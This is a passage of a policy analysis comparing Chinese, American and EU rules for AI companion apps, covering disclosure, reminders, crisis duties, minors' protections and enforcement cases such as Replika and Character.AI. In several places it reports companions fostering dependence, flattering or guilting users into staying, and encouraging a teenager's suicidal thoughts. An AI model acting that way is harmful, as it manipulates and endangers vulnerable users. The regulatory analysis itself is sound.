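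Alien Chat shows why this could be useful. Its developers prompted the model to ignore morality and law, which a supplier checking for abuse might have noticed. But there is a good case for holding only the app's operator responsible. Users and inspectors then know whom to approach, and the operator can share the risk with its supplier by contract. Model companies also have their own duties under the 2023 measures.

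Dong and Wang's plan puts privacy at risk too, because a supplier looking for emotional manipulation may have to examine users' conversations. It also weakens the protection they propose for suppliers, because a supplier that monitors its customers will find it much harder to claim ignorance.

Their third criticism is that the measures judge vulnerability by age alone and ignore mental condition. They concede the points that best answer this criticism, which are that age is easy to apply, that mental condition is sensitive personal information companies could misuse, and that special treatment could label people. An app can check a date of birth against an ID card, but no similar record shows who is currently emotionally fragile. The crisis duties in Article 13 also protect adults of any age, but they do little for a vulnerable person who is being drawn into dependence and has not reached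 a crisis.

Dong and Wang's fourth proposal is meant to find such people by testing users for risk before they can create a custom emotional partner or begin highly immersive role-play. They model the test on the checks a financial firm makes before selling a risky investment. The provider could use a questionnaire, signs in the user's behaviour and any medical evidence the user chose to supply. It would repeat the test if the user's behaviour changed sharply. Low-risk users would get the ordinary service, and those at some risk would get time limits or stronger warnings. High-risk users with no one to look after them could lose the most immersive features.

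The proposal sensibly bars providers from using the results for advertising or pricing, and lets users appeal to a human reviewer. Dong and Wang also say that results should not, in principle, exclude anyone from the service, but they would let providers close the features a high-risk user came for. For someone who wants only a virtual partner, that would be almost the same as exclusion.

If a doctor's assessment and an app's questionnaire disagree, Dong and Wang would have the provider follow whichever result better prevents risk. Suppose a woman who has recovered from depression wants an AI companion after her divorce. If the questionnaire rated her as high risk, that rating would prevail over her doctor's written opinion that she is well. She could appeal, but she would have to discuss her medical history with the companion app company.

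The comparison with finance is also weaker than it looks. A bank can ask how much money a customer could afford to lose, but a company offering AI companions has no equally clear question, because researchers have not established which users will become dependent or whether limiting their access would help. Before any regulator makes a test a condition of access, a provider could offer a voluntary one that recommends settings and check whether users who follow the advice fare better.

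## How the rules compare with those in the United States and Europe

New York and California passed laws on AI companions before China published its draft. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026, and both states passed much stricter laws for children in autumn 2026. The European Union has no law specifically for companions and relies mainly on its AI Act and its data protection rules. China's final measures require more of companion apps for adults than any of these laws do, but California's and New York's rules for children will soon be stricter than China's in several ways.

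### The first laws in California and New York

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, covers chatbots that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", according to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025). Because the test is what the chatbot can do rather than how the company advertises it, SB 243 probably covers a general chatbot that someone confides in every night, which was the hardest case under China's final measures. SB 243 exempts bots used only for customer service or office work, game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants.

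New York's definition is narrower. According to the full text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), it covers a system that simulates a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A virtual companion that never asks how its user feels might fall outside it. The law also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, and the maker of a general chatbot could try to use that exemption.

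In California, an operator has to tell an adult that a chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would be misled. Someone who designs her own AI boyfriend probably isn't misled, so she may never see a notice. New York requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and another at least every three hours. California also requires a notice every three hours, which must suggest a break, but only for users the operator knows are minors. Singer and Sheehan omit that condition when they compare this notice with China's two-hour reminder.

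Both states require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to refer them to a crisis service. Neither law requires operators to call the user's family. California operators must also publish their protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret, because an oversensitive detector would produce more referrals than one that reacted only to real danger.

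California lets anyone injured by a violation of its law sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and can seek up to $15,000 a day. The highest fine in China's final measures roughly equals two days of New York's maximum penalty. New York's bill originally let individuals sue too, but Xin writes that lawmakers removed this after objections that it would encourage too many lawsuits.

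### Stricter rules for children

SB 243 was weaker when it passed than when Senator Steve Padilla introduced it. The first version would have required operators to stop chatbots from giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that can encourage compulsive use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government intervention. Business groups opposed the bill's requirement for outside audits. According to Xin, lawmakers removed both provisions.

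A year later, SB 1119 brought back audits. The law is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported it.

Most of its duties start on 1 July 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Before launching a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess its risks to children and reduce those it finds. If it lets children use the chatbot, it must also apply these default settings, which only a parent can change:

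- no more than one hour in a single session;
- no more than two hours a day;
- no push notifications;
- no use of earlier conversations in later ones, with some flexibility for users aged 16 and 17.

Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, flattering the child excessively, claiming to have emotions or discouraging the child from taking breaks. The chatbot may not present a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going.

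California's law deals with some situations that China's rules handle poorly. China's exit rule probably doesn't cover a 1 a.m. message from a companion saying it misses the user, but California's ban on push notifications would block that message for a child. The draft also made no exception for a guardian who might harm the user. In California, an operator may not alert a parent about a suicide threat if doing so could put the child in serious danger, and it must tell the child when it sends an alert.

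When a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the statute lets the company either alert a parent or give the child a quick way to reach a crisis helpline, although Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents. A company that alerts a parent, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, must keep records of the risk for at least three years. China's draft would have let a guardian have such records deleted.

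SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties for known minors, including the three-hour reminder, and the amended section sets no separate date for the deletion. If the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for a new California law, minors will have neither the reminder nor the new time limits until July.

New York's new law starts on 1 January 2027. It bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors and for any user whose age the company has not checked, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). It defines the chatbots it covers much more broadly than the state's first law does. A homework helper, for example, is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

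Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the state's ban covers suggesting that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child, using flattery and encouraging secrecy. Governor Kathy Hochul said minors would no longer have access to chatbots that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends or girlfriends. A company that withdraws a 16-year-old's virtual boyfriend can probably offer her a virtual friend instead in China, but may not be able to in New York.

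The ban on flattery is vague in the same way as China's ban on excessive catering. A chatbot that says "well done" to a child after a maths test could be praising her or flattering her. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

Adults in New York will have to prove their age if they want a companion with these features. LaCasse writes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that providers must offer several ways to do this, including at least one that doesn't use government ID, and must then delete the age data. This is better for privacy than linking an ID number to an account that contains romantic chats, as some Chinese apps do.

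Twelve U.S. states had passed a chatbot safety law by July 2026. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills and warns of a patchwork that would complicate compliance but do little to protect children. She prefers better parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Companies have also tried to shape the bills. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that they want definitions that exempt some of their main products.

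### What Washington has done

The United States still had no federal law on AI companions when Hochul signed New York's bill in late October 2026. The best-known proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. Their original bill would ban AI companions for minors, require age checks for chatbot users and make chatbots disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human. Those disclosures would be four times as frequent as China's time reminder.

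The House of Representatives passed a broader package on children's online safety in June 2026, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package* (2026) describes its future as unclear because of differences with the Senate. In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some covering chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

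The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into AI companions in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to provide information. The FTC can use what it learns in later cases, but the inquiry does not require any company to change its product.

The federal government could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked officials to draft a federal law overriding many of them, though the draft was supposed to exempt child safety laws. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe AI models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Unless such a bill exempted child safety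 laws, it could remove most of the American rules described here.

### European law and the Replika case

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems from using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans them from exploiting someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause such harm.

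Both European bans apply if distorting someone's behaviour is the system's objective or its effect. An inspector can therefore use a companion's effect on its users as evidence, whereas China's ban on making dependence a "service objective" requires evidence of a purpose. Only the first European ban still requires some intent, because it includes the word "purposefully". The European rules also cover psychological harm to adults, which China's manipulation clause largely leaves out. But "significant harm" is a high threshold, and a companion that pleads with its user to stay another twenty minutes would probably not meet it.

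European law's list of vulnerabilities does not include loneliness. It does include disability, which could cover a user with dementia or a serious mental illness, so European law is less open to Dong and Wang's criticism that China's measures consider only age.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required providers to make sure that people know they are talking to an AI. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, describes this as a duty on every companion and chatbot provider, but the act makes an exception where it is obvious. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk systems, in some cases to December 2027, but not this duty. The high-risk rules matter to a companion app mainly if it reads emotions from a user's voice or face. China's draft would have required every provider to assess users' emotions, though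 providers could have done so from text alone.

Data protection law has had more effect on companion apps so far. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It found that the app did not check ages, even though the company said minors could not use it, and that the chatbot gave replies unsuitable for children. The authority was also concerned about risks to emotionally fragile people. It lifted the order in June 2023 on condition that Luka made changes. In May 2025 it announced a €5 million fine after finding that Luka had lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data and that its age checks were still inadequate. It opened a separate investigation into how the company trained its model.

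The authority fined Luka, a foreign company, about 200 times the maximum fine in China's final measures, and it did so without a law on AI companions. But data protection law does not regulate emotional attachment. If Luka had checked users' ages and handled their data properly, the authority would have had much less legal basis to object to a Replika character that made an adult feel guilty for leaving.

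EU countries must also apply a new product liability directive to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and allows claims for medically recognised psychological harm. European users will therefore have a clearer way to sue over a defective AI companion, but they must still prove the defect and the harm.

### The rules side by side

The table includes the American rules that start in 2027. "GDPR" is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

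| Subject | Chinese draft | Final measures | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that imitates a person and interacts emotionally | The same, if the interaction is sustained | Chatbots able to meet social needs | Companions with three listed features; most chatbots under the new law for minors | Any AI that deals directly with people |
| Disclosure | Always; pop-ups at first use, login and signs of dependence | Always; pop-up for dependence | If users would be misled; children also get notices | At the start, up to once a day | By first use, unless obvious |
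| Reminders | Pause after two hours | Mind the time every two hours | Every three hours for known minors; one-hour sessions from July 2027 | "Not a human" every three hours | None |
| Crisis response | Prepared reply, human takeover, call to a contact | Help or other intervention, call to a contact | Referral; for children in imminent danger, a parent alert or helpline link from July 2027 | Referral | No specific duty |
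| Minors | Guardian's consent for companions | No virtual partners or relatives; consent under 14 | No simulated romance or excessive flattery from July 2027 | Twelve banned features from January 2027 | Ban on exploiting age |
| Data | Separate consent to train on any chat | Separate consent for sensitive information | Privacy laws; extra limits for children | Privacy laws | GDPR |
| Checks before launch | Self-assessment sent to regulator | The same | Child risk assessment from July 2027, plus outside audits | Age checks from January 2027 | None specific to companions |
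| Enforcement | Regulators; no new fine | Regulators; up to 200,000 yuan | Injured users; also prosecutors under SB 1119 | Attorney general; $15,000 a day or $25,000 per violation | Authorities; up to 7% of turnover for banned manipulation |

Only China requires services to remind adults how long they have been using them, warn adults about dependence and call someone the user knows. The American laws mostly require only that services tell adults they are talking to a machine and refer them to a helpline.

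If an adult who has had a companion app for a month uses it from 19:00 to 23:30 one evening, the reminders she gets depend on where she lives, though none of the rules makes her stop. Under China's final measures, she receives reminders at 21:00 and 23:00. In New York, she sees a notice at 19:00, unless she has already had one that day, and another by 22:00. Both New York notices state that the companion is not human, but neither suggests a break. In California and the EU, she may receive no message at all, since she knows she is using AI.

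If she is 16 and the app knows it, SB 243 requires the app to remind her by 22:00 to take a break. From July 2027, Adam's Law would require it to end her session at 20:00 unless a parent had changed the default, and the app should not be offering her a romantic companion at all. She could come back for another hour later in the evening. The law does not define how long she must stay away first, which is also a problem with China's two-hour rule.

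### Inspectors and lawsuits

Singer and Sheehan contrast China's approach, which prescribes safety measures and has regulators supervise them, with California's, which sets fewer specific requirements and lets injured people sue. A Californian company can choose how to reduce a risk, knowing that it may have to pay if someone is hurt. Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability may work best for ongoing harm to individuals, and technical rules for larger threats. In February 2026 they noted that nobody had tested either approach at scale.

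Character.AI is the best example of what lawsuits can do. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to an AI character that encouraged his suicidal thoughts. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In November Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families.

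The company changed its rules for minors before any court had found it liable and before China had published its draft. The lawsuits were probably a major reason, though the FTC inquiry and new state laws were also adding pressure. Garcia sued under existing law, so she did not have to wait for legislators to define an AI companion.

But the lawsuit came after a child had died. The settlement also meant that no jury decided whether the product was defective, so other companies did not learn exactly what they had to change. The threat of liability also did not make the service safe for adults. When Liao and colleagues tested it in 2026, its characters still behaved harmfully in most conversations with simulated suicidal users. Companion apps also did poorly at referring those users to crisis help, although SB 243 was already in force. If the apps treat real Californians the same way, some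 operators may be breaking that law.

A right to damages is also worth less when a company has no money. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, October 2026). A US bankruptcy filing generally halts lawsuits against a company while a court deals with its debts. In early December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform (Character.AI, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, December 2026). At SB 243's minimum of $1,000 per violation, about 32,000 successful claims would use up that sum, even with no other creditors. The lawsuits may have contributed to the bankruptcy, but the company also earned very little per user.

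Character.AI's bankruptcy made users' private chats an asset that could be sold. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026) describes the states' objection. The company now says adults' data will move to the buyer with the service, but under-18s' accounts and data will not. China's final measures restrict passing chats to third parties, but do not specify what happens to the chats if a provider fails.

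China's method can work earlier than lawsuits, because a regulator can demand a safety report or stop a service before anyone is hurt. But it depends on regulators choosing to act, whereas a grieving parent in California can sue without a regulator's permission. No fine or summons under China's final measures had become public by early December 2026, so it is too soon to say that supervision has done better than lawsuits.

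The two methods have also become more alike. Adam's Law requires assessments before launch and sets exact time limits, as a Chinese regulation might. It also requires an outside auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury, whereas Chinese providers assess themselves. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, so American enforcement no longer depends mainly on lawsuits by injured users.

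### Does America protect choice and China protect values?

Xin attributes the differences to each country's assumptions about users. She says American law treats AI as a neutral tool and the user as a rational person who can decide how close to get to it. The law provides information and steps in only for extreme dangers such as suicide, an approach she calls procedural defence. In her view, Chinese law treats users as vulnerable people with families and social ties, and requires companies to build social values into their products.

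For adults, the table largely supports her. California requires companion services to tell adults that a companion is artificial if they might be misled, then leaves the relationship up to them. China's final measures also forbid excessive catering that makes adults dependent and damages their real relationships. China also requires training data to match a set of official values, which no American rule in the table does.

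Xin's thesis fits the American laws of autumn 2026 badly. She compared the draft with California's SB 243 and New York's first law, before either state had passed its new rules for children. The new rules go well beyond informing children and letting them choose. They regulate what a chatbot may claim to feel, how much it may praise a child and whether it may encourage the child to rely on it for comfort. They build a view of healthy relationships into the product, often in more detail than China's rules do.

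China also moved away from the position Xin describes. The final measures dropped the draft's ban on AI relatives for older people, its requirement that training data reflect traditional culture, and its ban on services simply for damaging relationships. Some of China's rules also protect individual choice. One requires a user's separate consent before training on sensitive chats, a choice neither American companion law gives adults.

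The difference Xin describes may also come less from values than from constitutional law. She notes that American courts have treated computer code and some platform decisions about content as protected speech. A legislature that wanted to ban emotional manipulation of adults might therefore settle for requiring a notice and a suicide protocol, which are easier to defend in court. If a company challenges New York's ban on flattery, the case will be a good test of this explanation.

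Europe's approach differs from both China's and that of the United States. The AI Act bans some manipulation of adults, even those who chose the service freely, but it does not require a chatbot to promote official values or protect a user's friendships. A country can therefore treat users as vulnerable without adopting the rest of China's approach.
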